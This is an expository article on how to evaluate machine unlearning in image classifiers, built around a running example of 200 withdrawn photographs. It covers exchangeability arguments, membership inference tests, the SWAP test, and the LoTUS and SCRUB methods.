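# Judging machine unlearning by whether forgotten data looks unseen

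## What unlearning removes, and what counts as unseen data

Machine unlearning means removing the influence that particular training examples had on an already trained model. This is harder than deleting a file stored in one place in a database, because training a neural network slightly adjusts millions of numerical weights for every example, and nobody can identify the weights that hold one photograph. The demand for removal comes largely from privacy law. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces the field to deletion rights like those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

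The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, argued that systems should be able to forget data on request. One reason was privacy, and another was security, since attackers can plant misleading examples in a training set. They also gave an everyday reason. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for a television show, and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

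The obvious way to unlearn data is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took more than a day for a single bad sample. Cao and Yang cut the time to under a second by rewriting the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a few stored sums. They could then subtract the sample from those sums. This method works well for simple models based on counts but poorly for neural networks, because each training step depends on the steps before it, so removing one example from an early step changes all the later ones.

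The measure of completeness in "Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" has lasted better than its unlearning method. The paper defines unlearning as complete if the system gives the same prediction as a retrained one on every possible input, and it measures completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two agree. A mistake that both systems make counts as agreement.

### A classifier and 200 withdrawn photographs

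Suppose a company trains a classifier on 50,000 photographs from its users to sort images into ten classes, such as cats and chairs. One user then withdraws 200 photographs. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar scenario from a 2023 competition with 1,121 teams, in which a model estimated people's ages from their faces and some of those people asked for deletion.

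Write $D$ for the full training set, $\mathcal{A}$ for the learning algorithm and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning algorithm. The rest of the vocabulary follows.

| Term | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | $S$ | the 200 withdrawn photographs |
| Retain set | $D \setminus S$ | the other 49,800 |
| Unseen set | | photographs that neither training nor unlearning has used |
| Original model | $\mathcal{A}(D)$ | the classifier after training on all 50,000 |
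| Retrained model | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$ | a new classifier, trained from scratch on the 49,800 |
| Unlearned model | $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D)$ | what the unlearning method makes of the original model |

Developers usually hold back a test set to check a model's accuracy. Those images are the natural choice for an unseen set, unless the unlearning method used them while adjusting the weights, as some methods do. The unseen set also has to resemble the forget set. If the user withdrew photos of cats and the company compared them with unseen photos of lorries, the classifier would respond differently to the two groups for reasons unrelated to whether it had been trained on them.

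### The formal definition

Training involves chance. The initial weights are random, and so is the order in which the algorithm goes through the examples, so retraining twice on the same 49,800 photographs yields two slightly different models. A definition of success therefore has to compare two distributions of models. The standard one says that $\mathcal{U}$ performs $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

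$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta.$$

For any property a model might have, let $R$ be the set of all models that have it. The probabilities that a retrained model and an unlearned model have the property may differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small allowance $\delta$, in either direction. Suppose the property is "classifies this withdrawn photograph as a cat", and 60% of retraining runs produce a model that does so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, between about 55% and 65% of unlearning runs must also produce such a model. This range is a little narrower than the property alone would require, because the inequalities also cover the opposite property. When $\varepsilon$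 and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

The only known way to achieve exact unlearning in a neural network is to retrain all or part of the model. Other methods are approximate, and their developers generally cannot calculate $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so they have to estimate these values by experiment.

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard for data analysis under which adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of results. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) dates the first definition of unlearning based on differential privacy to 2019. Several variants followed in 2021. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) restates the one by Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh, in which the unlearning algorithm receives only the old weights, the deletion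 request and a short summary of the training data. In the version above, the algorithm receives all of $D$.

### Why the retrained model still recognises most of the photographs

Under the definition, an unlearned model can still classify the forgotten photographs correctly. A classifier retrained without them has learned what cats look like from thousands of other cats, so it will generalise to most of the withdrawn ones as well. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) say in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that unlearning has to remove only the additional knowledge that the model has because it trained on the forget set.

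Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, trained networks on halves of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The networks classified about 97% of their training images correctly and about 85% of the test images. For a retrained model, a forget set drawn at random is provably indistinguishable from unseen data. So if the withdrawn photographs resemble the rest and the company's classifier has the same accuracy as these networks, the original model gets about 194 of the 200 right and a retrained model about 170. An unlearned model that got all 200 wrong would be much further from the retrained model than the original was.

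This overshoot happens in practice, and Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call it over-forgetting in *FaLW*. They used SalUn, an established unlearning method, to remove a random fifth of CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred classes. The unlearned model gave the forgotten images consistently lower probabilities than a retrained model did. Yet papers still commonly treat low accuracy on the forget set as a sign of success, as *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) notes.

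### Overconfidence and membership inference

The gap between 194 and 170 reflects only training's effect on whether answers are right or wrong. A classifier gives each class a probability, and training raises the probability of the correct class on the training examples. The usual measure of this is the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. A photograph that gets 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one that gets 0.80 has a loss of 0.22. The classifier may get both right, but the first looks more like a training example. Yu and colleagues state as a general rule that, other things equal, a model that trained on an example is more confident in its label than a model that did not.

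A membership inference attack uses this difference to guess whether an example was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) built the attack from "shadow" models, which imitate the target but whose training data the attacker knows. The attacker trains a second classifier on the shadow models' outputs to recognize training members, then applies it to the target's outputs.

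*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to draw an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same distribution. The attacker, who can query the model, guesses whether the example came from the training set. The simplest strategy is to answer "member" whenever the model's loss on the example falls below some threshold.

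Most attacks give each example a score, and AUC (the area under the curve that plots true alarms against false alarms) measures how well the scores separate members from non-members. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. To test unlearning, one treats the forget set as the members and the unseen set as the non-members. An AUC near 0.5 then means that this attack finds no difference between them. A value well below 0.5 is also a bad sign, because an attacker could reverse the guesses. It suggests that the model has become noticeably less confident on the forgotten photographs than on unseen ones.

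An AUC of 0.5 proves less than one would like, partly because the result depends on the attack. Melis and colleagues ran two versions of the same attack on CIFAR-10. The version that used less compute trained shadow models only without the examples in question, and it reached an AUC of 0.53. The full version, which also trained shadow models with those examples, reached 0.61. Someone who had run only the first version would have thought the classifier leaked almost nothing.

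AUC is also an average, so it can hide the exposure of a few individuals. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on everybody else. Its average score barely beats chance, though it fully exposes some people. Conversely, their loss-threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 model was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. They therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members.

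### Memorisation

The 200 photographs will not all have left the same mark. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the standard measure of how much a single example matters to the model's prediction on that same example. For example $i$, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A}, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

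The first term is the chance that a model trained on everything predicts the label, and the second is the same chance for a model trained on everything except this example. Triantafillou and colleagues' 2026 paper illustrates the score with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A network can learn this label if the photograph is in the training set, but no other example would lead it to call a cat a chair, so the score is close to 1. A correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat scores close to 0, because the network can learn the label from other cat photographs. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5 for calling a label memorised.

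On average over datasets, the mean score equals the gap between training and test accuracy. This gap is roughly 0.12 for the CIFAR-10 networks above, but the same mean could come from a few fully memorised images or many slightly memorised ones.

Calculating the scores directly would take millions of training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead estimated them by training thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing, for every example, the models that had included it with those that had not. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. The images with high scores were either mislabelled or unusual, while those with low scores looked typical of their class.

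So for most ordinary cats among the 200, the original model already predicts what a retrained model would predict, and unlearning has little to change beyond some excess confidence, which the score does not measure. For the mislabelled cat, however, successful unlearning changes the prediction from "chair" to "cat", which is correct but no longer matches the label.

### An early metric and three criteria

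The idea of judging unlearning by a membership test goes back at least to Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Forget*. Their metric, the forgetting rate, counts how many forgotten examples the test reclassifies from "member" to "unknown":

$$FR = \frac{AF - BF}{BT}.$$

$BT$ and $BF$ are the numbers of forgotten examples that the test classifies as members and non-members before unlearning, and $AF$ is the number it classifies as non-members afterwards. The unlearning method in the same paper, Forsaken, adjusts the network until its outputs on the forget set resemble its average outputs on data from outside the training set. For ordinary images, Liu and colleagues computed that average from 1,000 test images, so their method was an early use of a standard similar to the unseen-data criterion.

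Their results also show a weakness in the metric. In one experiment they removed 200 CIFAR-10 images, of which the membership test had flagged 167 as members. Full retraining had a forgetting rate of only 85.32%. The test still classified about 25 of the images as members, although the retrained network had never trained on them, because the network generalised well enough to give confident predictions for them. Forsaken scored 88.63%, higher than retraining. If the aim is a model that never had the data, the target is the retrained model's forgetting rate rather than 100%, and exceeding that rate is not an improvement.

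The literature disagrees on what unlearning should achieve. Under the unseen-data criterion, unlearning succeeds if the model behaves on the forget set as it does on an unseen set from a similar distribution. The retraining criterion requires that nobody can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The concept-removal criterion requires the model to behave as if it had trained on no examples of the whole class, concept or behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues would use "unlearning" only for this last goal and call the removal of particular examples "untraining".

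## Why a random forget set should look unseen to a retrained model

If the forget set is chosen at random from the training data, a model retrained without it treats those examples like any other unseen data from the same source. An unlearned model has to behave like the retrained one, so it should treat the forget set like unseen data too.

Most unlearning experiments use random forget sets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, describe the usual task as removing a small random subset, 5% to 20% of the training data. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that nearly all methods have been tested only on forget sets picked at random, either from all classes or from within one. Real users' requests differ because people don't choose at random what to withdraw.

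### Swapping forgotten and unseen photographs

If the company instead picks the 200 photographs to remove from its classifier's training set by lottery, and it also holds 200 unseen photographs from the same source, then chance alone decides which of these 400 are forgotten and which are unseen. The two groups are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a forgotten photograph with an unseen one gives an equally likely arrangement, whatever the other 49,800 photographs are.

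The retrained model depends only on the 49,800 photographs in the retain set and on the randomness of training. The exchange affects neither, so the model stays the same. Now give an attacker the retrained model $f$ and one photograph, either a random forgotten one, $x_S$, or a random unseen one, $x_U$. The pairs $(f, x_S)$ and $(f, x_U)$ have the same distribution, so for any attack $a$,

$$\Pr[a(f, x_S) = \text{forgotten}] = \Pr[a(f, x_U) = \text{forgotten}].$$

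If this shared probability is $q$, the attack is right with probability $q$ on forgotten photographs and $1-q$ on unseen ones. When both kinds are equally common, its success rate is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$, the same as guessing. The argument holds however much computing power the attacker has, and even if the attacker can read the model's weights.

The argument does not hold for the original model, which trained on the forgotten photographs but not on the unseen ones. Swapping a forgotten photograph with an unseen one before training would have produced a different model, and a membership test checks for traces of that difference.

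The guarantee holds on average over random draws. A particular draw might put most of the blurry photographs into the forget set, and then even a retrained model would do worse on it than on the unseen set.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) introduces a method that directly targets the behaviour a model shows on unseen data. It takes a batch of forgotten images, finds held-out images with the same mix of classes, and averages the original model's predictions on them. It then trains the model towards this average on the forgotten batch. But every image in the batch gets the same target, so in a batch of half cats and half lorries, each forgotten cat gets a target that is about half lorry. A good classifier would not predict this for an unseen cat, so the ordinary training on the retain set, which runs alongside, has to counteract it.

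### A bound on the gap in accuracy

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, turned the argument into a bound on accuracy. Write $\mathrm{Acc}_S$ for the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set $S$, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{unseen}}$ for the accuracy it would have on an endless supply of unseen data. Their Lemma 1 says that for a random forget set and any gap $t$,

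$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{unseen}} - \mathrm{Acc}_S| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2|S|t^2}.$$

The retrained model never depended on the forget set, so each forgotten photograph is a fresh draw for it. Each photograph scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. The expected score is $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{unseen}}$ if the training data and the unseen data come from the same distribution. The bound then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities.

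With 200 forgotten photographs, the chance of a gap of 10 percentage points or more is at most 3.7%. With 5,000, the same bound applies to a gap of 2 points or more. The same reasoning applies to other bounded measures, such as the probability that the model gives the correct class. The loss has no upper limit, so it has to be adjusted first.

The lemma is part of an argument against gradient ascent, a family of unlearning methods that run training in reverse on the forget set to raise the loss there. Raising the loss on a random forget set risks over-forgetting because, by the lemma, a retrained model's accuracy there is close to its test accuracy. In Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, most runs either barely changed the original model or damaged it. When they removed 10 random images, some runs came close to retraining, but only with the right learning rate and stopping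 point. Without retrained models for comparison, someone using the method would not know which runs those were.

They also claim that lowering performance on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance. The lemma alone does not prove this, because it applies to models that never depended on the forget set, whereas gradient ascent uses the forget set directly. A large enough network could in principle learn to fail on exactly those images and still do well on everything else, which would also be a failure of unlearning.

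### What 50 or 5,000 images can reveal

Suppose a retrained model gets 91% of unseen images right. Its accuracy on $n$ random forgotten images then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{n}},$$

which is about 0.4 points for 5,000 images and 4 points for 50. Results usually fall within two standard errors, so we would expect between about 90% and 92% in the first case and anything from 83% to 99% in the second.

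Suppose unlearning failed completely and the model still gets 99% of the forget set right. With 5,000 images, its 8-point excess over a retrained model is 20 standard errors, which is easy to detect. Even a leftover excess of one point would probably show up. With 50 images, the failed model gets 49 or 50 right, but a retrained model would also get at least 49 right about 5% of the time. A test on 50 images can therefore barely detect a complete failure and would rarely detect a partial one.

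AUC has similar limits. If the forget set and the unseen set each contain $n$ images and are exchangeable, the standard error of an attack's AUC is roughly $1/\sqrt{6n}$.

| Images in the forget set | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 points | 0.058 |
| 200 | 2.0 points | 0.029 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 0.006 |

An AUC of 0.53 is about one standard error above the 0.5 expected from guessing when each group has 200 images, and about five when each has 5,000. The 0.4-point standard error for the difference in accuracy assumes that the accuracy on unseen data is known exactly. If the company measures that accuracy on another 5,000 images, the standard error rises to about 0.6 points.

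Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence on size with a different kind of test. They split a group of images into two halves and measured the statistical dependence between the network's internal activations on each half, reasoning that images used together to train a network leave a shared trace. On retrained models, the forget set looked more like test data than like the retain set, as expected from the exchangeability argument. They also used the test to tell groups of forgotten images from groups of retained ones. For ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data forgotten, the F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.87 for groups of 400 images and 0.99 for groups of 2,000. On a simpler network, the scores were lower, at 0.69 and 0.81.

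### The unlearning sample inference game

*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) builds the exchange of forgotten and unseen examples into a formal game. A challenger runs the unlearning method, and an adversary then attacks the result by trying to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones. The game otherwise resembles the membership inference game.

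The game first randomly splits a finite dataset into a retain set, a forget set and an unseen set, the last two of equal size. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets together, then unlearns the forget set. A secret coin flip decides whether the adversary will receive examples from the forget set or the unseen set for the rest of the game. The adversary can query the unlearned model and request as many examples as it likes before guessing which set they come from. Some examples can come up more often than others, which lets the game give extra weight to sensitive data.

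The adversary's score is called its advantage. For a split $s$, let $p_s^{\text{forget}}$ be the probability that the adversary answers "forgotten" when the examples really are forgotten, and $p_s^{\text{unseen}}$ the probability that it gives the same answer when they are unseen. Over all $N$ possible splits,

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \left(p_s^{\text{forget}} - p_s^{\text{unseen}}\right)\right|.$$

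The quality of an unlearning method is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve against it.

Tu and colleagues proved that every adversary has zero advantage against retraining. Each split has a partner with the same retain set but the forget and unseen sets swapped. Retraining uses only the retain set, so it produces the same distribution of models for both partners. Because the forgotten examples in one split are the unseen examples in the other, the two splits contribute equal and opposite terms to the sum. Every split has such a partner, so the total is zero. The proof needs no assumption about where the data came from, because the random split alone makes the two sets exchangeable.

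They also proved a limit for approximate methods. If a method satisfies the formal definition of unlearning with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{Adv} \le 2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right).$$

If a method meets the definition with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, no adversary can have an advantage above about 0.12. Passing the test is therefore a necessary condition for meeting the definition. If an attack consistently exceeds that advantage over random splits, the method does not meet the definition at those values.

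### The SWAP test

No one can run an unlearning method on every possible split, so the SWAP test averages the results from two: a random split and the same split with the forget and unseen sets exchanged.

Tu and colleagues use an example of six images, A to F, to show why this helps. An attack on a retrained model flags A, E and F as forgotten because of what those images look like. If the forget set is D, E and F, the attack flags two of the three forgotten images and one of the three unseen ones, so retraining seems to have leaked information about the forgotten images. If the forget set is A, B and C, the attack flags one forgotten image and two unseen ones. The example also includes two imperfect methods, which raise the attack's score on every forgotten image by 0.1 and 0.2, enough to push some of them over the threshold for a flag. The table gives the share of forgotten images flagged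 minus the share of unseen images flagged.

| Forget set | Retraining | Slightly imperfect method | Worse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, B, C | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average (SWAP) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

On the first split alone, retraining and the two imperfect methods get the same score, so subtracting the retrained model's score would not distinguish them. Averaging over the swap ranks all three correctly.

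Two independent random splits can't replace a swap, because they will probably put some images in the forget set both times and others in the unseen set both times. An adversary that has a list of these images can request examples until one from the list comes up, then answer correctly without looking at the model. Its advantage is 1 even against retraining. After a swap, every image has been in each set once, so such a list doesn't help the adversary.

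The SWAP test requires training a second original model on the swapped split. It therefore suits a laboratory comparing unlearning methods better than a company that wants to check the one model it has deployed.

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data to forget, retraining scored 0.993 for quality. The best approximate method that Tu and colleagues tried was selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the connections that matter most for the forget set. It scored 0.888. Leaving the model unchanged scored 0.587, a surprisingly high figure that they attribute partly to weak attacks. The definition requires the best possible adversary, but they had to use the strongest of a few existing ones, each of which judges one image at a time.

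### Models that pass without unlearning

Passing the test does not prove that a method has unlearned anything. The exchangeability argument requires only that the retrained model dep
 on neither the forget set nor the unseen set, and this is true of many other models too.

A model that outputs "cat" for every image passes the test. Its predictions on forgotten and unseen images are the same, so an attack on them has an AUC of exactly 0.5. An untrained network with random weights also passes. When Zhang and colleagues ran their dependence test on such a network, training and test images did not differ significantly ($p = 0.08$), but on a trained network they did ($p \approx 5 \times 10^{-11}$). The constant model and the untrained network hold no information about the forget set, so in a narrow sense it is correct that they pass. But both are useless as classifiers, so any evaluation also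 has to check accuracy on test data.

An original model that never memorised its training data is a bigger problem, because it can still be useful. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, contains many near-duplicates, so removing some images changes little. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 original models with 100 retrained ones on MNIST by measuring the distance between the two groups' predictions on each image. With 10% of the training data removed, the 95th-percentile distance was 1.79 on forgotten images and 1.71 on validation images. The original models therefore differed from the retrained ones only slightly more on forgotten images than on images neither group had trained on. The researchers conclude that any method can seem to succeed on MNIST by doing very little.

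Tu and colleagues' results fit this. Retraining only the network's final layer, which leaves most of the weights unchanged, had a quality of 0.976 on MNIST and 0.464 on CIFAR-100. They also trained CIFAR-10 models with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example. At their strictest setting, $\varepsilon = 50$, the original model scored 0.972 without any unlearning, although its accuracy fell from 66% to 48.5%. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 is far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the high score shows only that the attacks found little.

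A simple precaution is to run the same test on the original model first. If the original model passes, a pass after unlearning is no evidence that the method did anything.

Even if the original model treats the forget set like unseen data, there may still be something to remove. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images most exposed to a membership attack and retrained on the other 45,000. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack had identified 1.5% of all the members before the removal. Counting only the 45,000 safer images, that figure should have dropped to 0.1%, but after retraining it was 0.6%. Images that had been safe became exposed once the more unusual ones were gone. If a company left 200 photographs in its training set because they had passed the test without any unlearning, other people's deletions could later expose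 them.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* points out that accuracy, like AUC, can hide what happens to individual examples. Suppose an unlearned model still calls the mislabelled cat a chair but now gets one ordinary cat wrong. A retrained model would call both of them cats. Each model would match one of the two labels, so their accuracy would be the same.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, measured how much an average can hide in re-identification, the task of recognising the same person across different cameras. They deliberately kept training on 14 of the 676 people due for deletion. Their average score and the membership attacks showed nothing unusual until they raised the share of people kept in training from 2% to 5%. Even at 2%, ranking people individually placed all 14 among the top 15. The ranking compares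 the unlearned model's loss on each image with the losses of models that never trained on that image, not with its loss on other images. A difficult photograph is therefore equally difficult for every model in the comparison.

### The general form of the criterion

The proof requires the forget set and the unseen set to be exchangeable once the retain set is fixed. One way to ensure this is to draw the forget set at random from the whole training set. Another is to draw it at random from a single class, such as cats, and use an unseen set that contains only that class. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, compare forgotten CIFAR-10 images from one class with an equal number of held-out images from the same class. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applies the same requirement to database tables and adds that the two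 sets must not share any rows.

Matching the type of data may still not be enough, because the retain set can hold examples related to the test data. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, had this problem with eICU, a collection of intensive-care records in which one person can have several entries. Their test data included people who also appeared in the retain set. A model could do well on those people because it had trained on their other records, and do badly on people whose records had all been deleted. Even a retrained model would then seem to treat the forget set differently from unseen data. Mu and Klabjan therefore compared the deleted people with people who did not appear in the training data.

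The general criterion is that forgotten data should look like unseen data from its own distribution, given what the retain set contains. If a user withdraws all 200 of their photographs, the fair comparison is with photographs from people the classifier has never trained on. If the user instead withdraws 200 out of 400, the other 200 stay in the retain set, and a retrained model may well recognise the user's cat from those, so the comparison photographs should also come from users who have other photographs in the retain set.

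## Setting the target from unseen images: the LoTUS method and its metric

An approximate unlearning method needs a stopping point. If a retrained classifier would get 170 of the 200 withdrawn photographs right, the method should bring the company's classifier down to about 170. But the company can't measure that figure without retraining, the expense it wanted to avoid. In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) estimate it from unseen images and state the assumptions this requires.

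### Global and subset-specific information

Spartalis and colleagues divide what a model has learned about a set of images into two parts. Global information comes from features shared across the whole dataset, such as the body shape of cats. Subset-specific information comes from details of particular images, such as one cat's fur pattern. Unlearning should remove the subset-specific information about the forgotten images and keep the global information.

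They express the split with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $X$ be an image from the whole dataset, $X_S$ an image from the forget set, and $f(X_S)$ the model's output on it. Then

$$I(f(X_S);X_S) = I(f(X_S);X) + I(f(X_S);X_S \mid X).$$

The left side is the total information, the first term on the right is the global part, and the last term is the subset-specific part. A retrained model was not trained on the forgotten images, so its subset-specific part should be zero for them. The same should hold for the original model on unseen images. Spartalis and colleagues therefore use the original model's total information about unseen images to estimate its global information about the forgotten ones.

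This step relies on what they call the "Assumption of Distributional Similarity": the forget set and the unseen set follow the same distribution, both in visual features and in their mix of classes. The retain set must also still contain images of each forgotten class (for a whole class, LoTUS aims for zero accuracy instead). Because mutual information is hard to estimate, they replace it with accuracy. Writing $U$ for the unseen set, the target is

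$$\mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{unlearned}}, S) = \mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{original}}, U).$$

If the company's original classifier gets 85% of unseen photographs right, the unlearned one should get 85% of the withdrawn photographs right, or 170 out of 200.

The information-theoretic derivation suggests the accuracy target but doesn't prove it. A network gives slightly different probabilities for almost every photograph, so its output usually identifies which of the 200 photographs went in. The total information is then $\log_2 200$, about 7.6 bits, for both the original and the retrained model, whatever either has memorised. The derivation also relies on Fano's inequality to reach accuracy, but that inequality concerns the chance of guessing the input image from the output, whereas accuracy concerns the image's class. The exchangeability argument better supports part of the target, since a retrained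 model should be about equally accurate on a random forget set and on unseen data.

### Steering with a temperature

LoTUS (Logits Tempering Unlearning Strategy) starts with two copies of the original model: a teacher that never changes and a student that becomes the unlearned model. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions after LoTUS has altered them. On retained images, LoTUS makes the teacher's predictions nearly certain. On forgotten images, it usually makes them less certain, which counteracts the overconfidence that training produced.

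A number called the temperature, $\tau$, controls the blurring. If the teacher gives class $i$ the probability $\pi_i$, the student's target for that class is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_i + g_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where $g_i$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. LoTUS resets the temperature in each pass through the data:

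$$\tau = \exp\big(\alpha\,[\mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{unlearned}}, S) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{original}}, U)]\big).$$

The experiments use $\alpha = 2$. Suppose the student starts with 97% accuracy on the withdrawn photographs and the target is 85%. The difference is 0.12, so the temperature is $e^{0.24}$, or about 1.27. Leaving the noise aside, a prediction of 99% cat and 1% dog becomes roughly 97% and 3%. As the student approaches the target, the temperature approaches 1. If the student overshoots to 80%, the temperature drops to about 0.90 and a 99% prediction becomes 99.4%, which should restore some of the lost confidence.

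Blurring alone never changes which class comes first, so it can't directly lower accuracy. The noise is added to change which class comes first. This kind of noise puts each class first with exactly the probability the teacher gave it. If the teacher is 99% confident that a photograph shows a cat, another class comes first in only 1% of the student's targets for that photograph. The temperature doesn't affect this rate, because it divides the noise and the log-probabilities alike. A student that learned the average of its noisy targets perfectly would still put the teacher's choice first on every forgotten photograph, so its accuracy would not fall.

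The results fit this reasoning. Spartalis and colleagues tested LoTUS on four datasets, each with two common kinds of image network, a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. In all eight cases, the unlearned model was more accurate on the forget set than the retrained model, by between 1 and 39 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the unlearned ResNet18 still classified 91% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 58% for the retrained model.

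The LoTUS paper argues that high accuracy on forgotten images is not a sign of poor unlearning. It reasons that this accuracy keeps the model useful even on those images, and that the model's predicted probabilities were closer to a retrained model's than those of most rival methods. But LoTUS's stated objective was to match accuracy on forgotten images to accuracy on unseen ones. The unlearned ResNet18 classified only 55% of Tiny-ImageNet's test images correctly, so its accuracy on forgotten and unseen images still differed widely.

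### Rewinding in SCRUB

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* introduced the unlearning method SCRUB in 2023, which could already use unseen images to choose its stopping point. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. This can push the error on the forget set too high for privacy, so an optional last step, called rewinding, goes back to an earlier version of the model.

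The developer assembles a validation set with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, the validation set does too. SCRUB saves a copy of the model after every pass through the data. At the end, it measures the final model's error on the validation set, then picks the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that validation error.

In one experiment, SCRUB removed 100 images of a single CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet. A simple membership attack then distinguished forgotten images from test images with 78% accuracy, up from 65% on the original model. Guessing would give 50%. Rewinding to an earlier saved copy lowered the attack's accuracy to 59%, close to the 54% for the retrained model. In the other three experiments with this attack, the last saved copy was already the closest match, so rewinding changed nothing.

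Unlike LoTUS, SCRUB measures its reference on the model at the end of unlearning. The reasoning is that this model has forgotten as much as it will, so whatever it still gets right on the validation images comes from generalising from the retain set. This helps when the original model learned a lot about such images in general from the forget set, because the final model may have lost that knowledge, which a retrained model would also lack. But the reference also includes any damage SCRUB did to the model. If a retrained model would misclassify 15% of unseen cats and SCRUB's final model misclassifies 40%, the target for rewinding is 40% rather than 15%.

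### The original model in place of the retrained one

The LoTUS target involves two substitutions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{retrained}}, S) \approx \mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{retrained}}, U) \approx \mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{original}}, U).$$

Exchangeability justifies the first substitution, which replaces forgotten images with unseen ones, but has no bearing on the second, which replaces the retrained model with the original. Neither model trained on the unseen images, but the original trained on more data, which may have made it better at images like these.

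Results from Mirlach and colleagues allow a separate check of each substitution. They removed random parts of two datasets and measured both models' accuracy in per cent. The second network, Swin-T, is a type of Vision Transformer.

| Network and data | Share forgotten | Retrained model, forget set | Retrained model, test set | Original model, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
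| | 10% | 94.3 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| | 50% | 90.9 | 90.3 | 94.2 |
| Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 61.5 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| | 10% | 59.5 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| | 50% | 48.3 | 48.0 | 61.2 |

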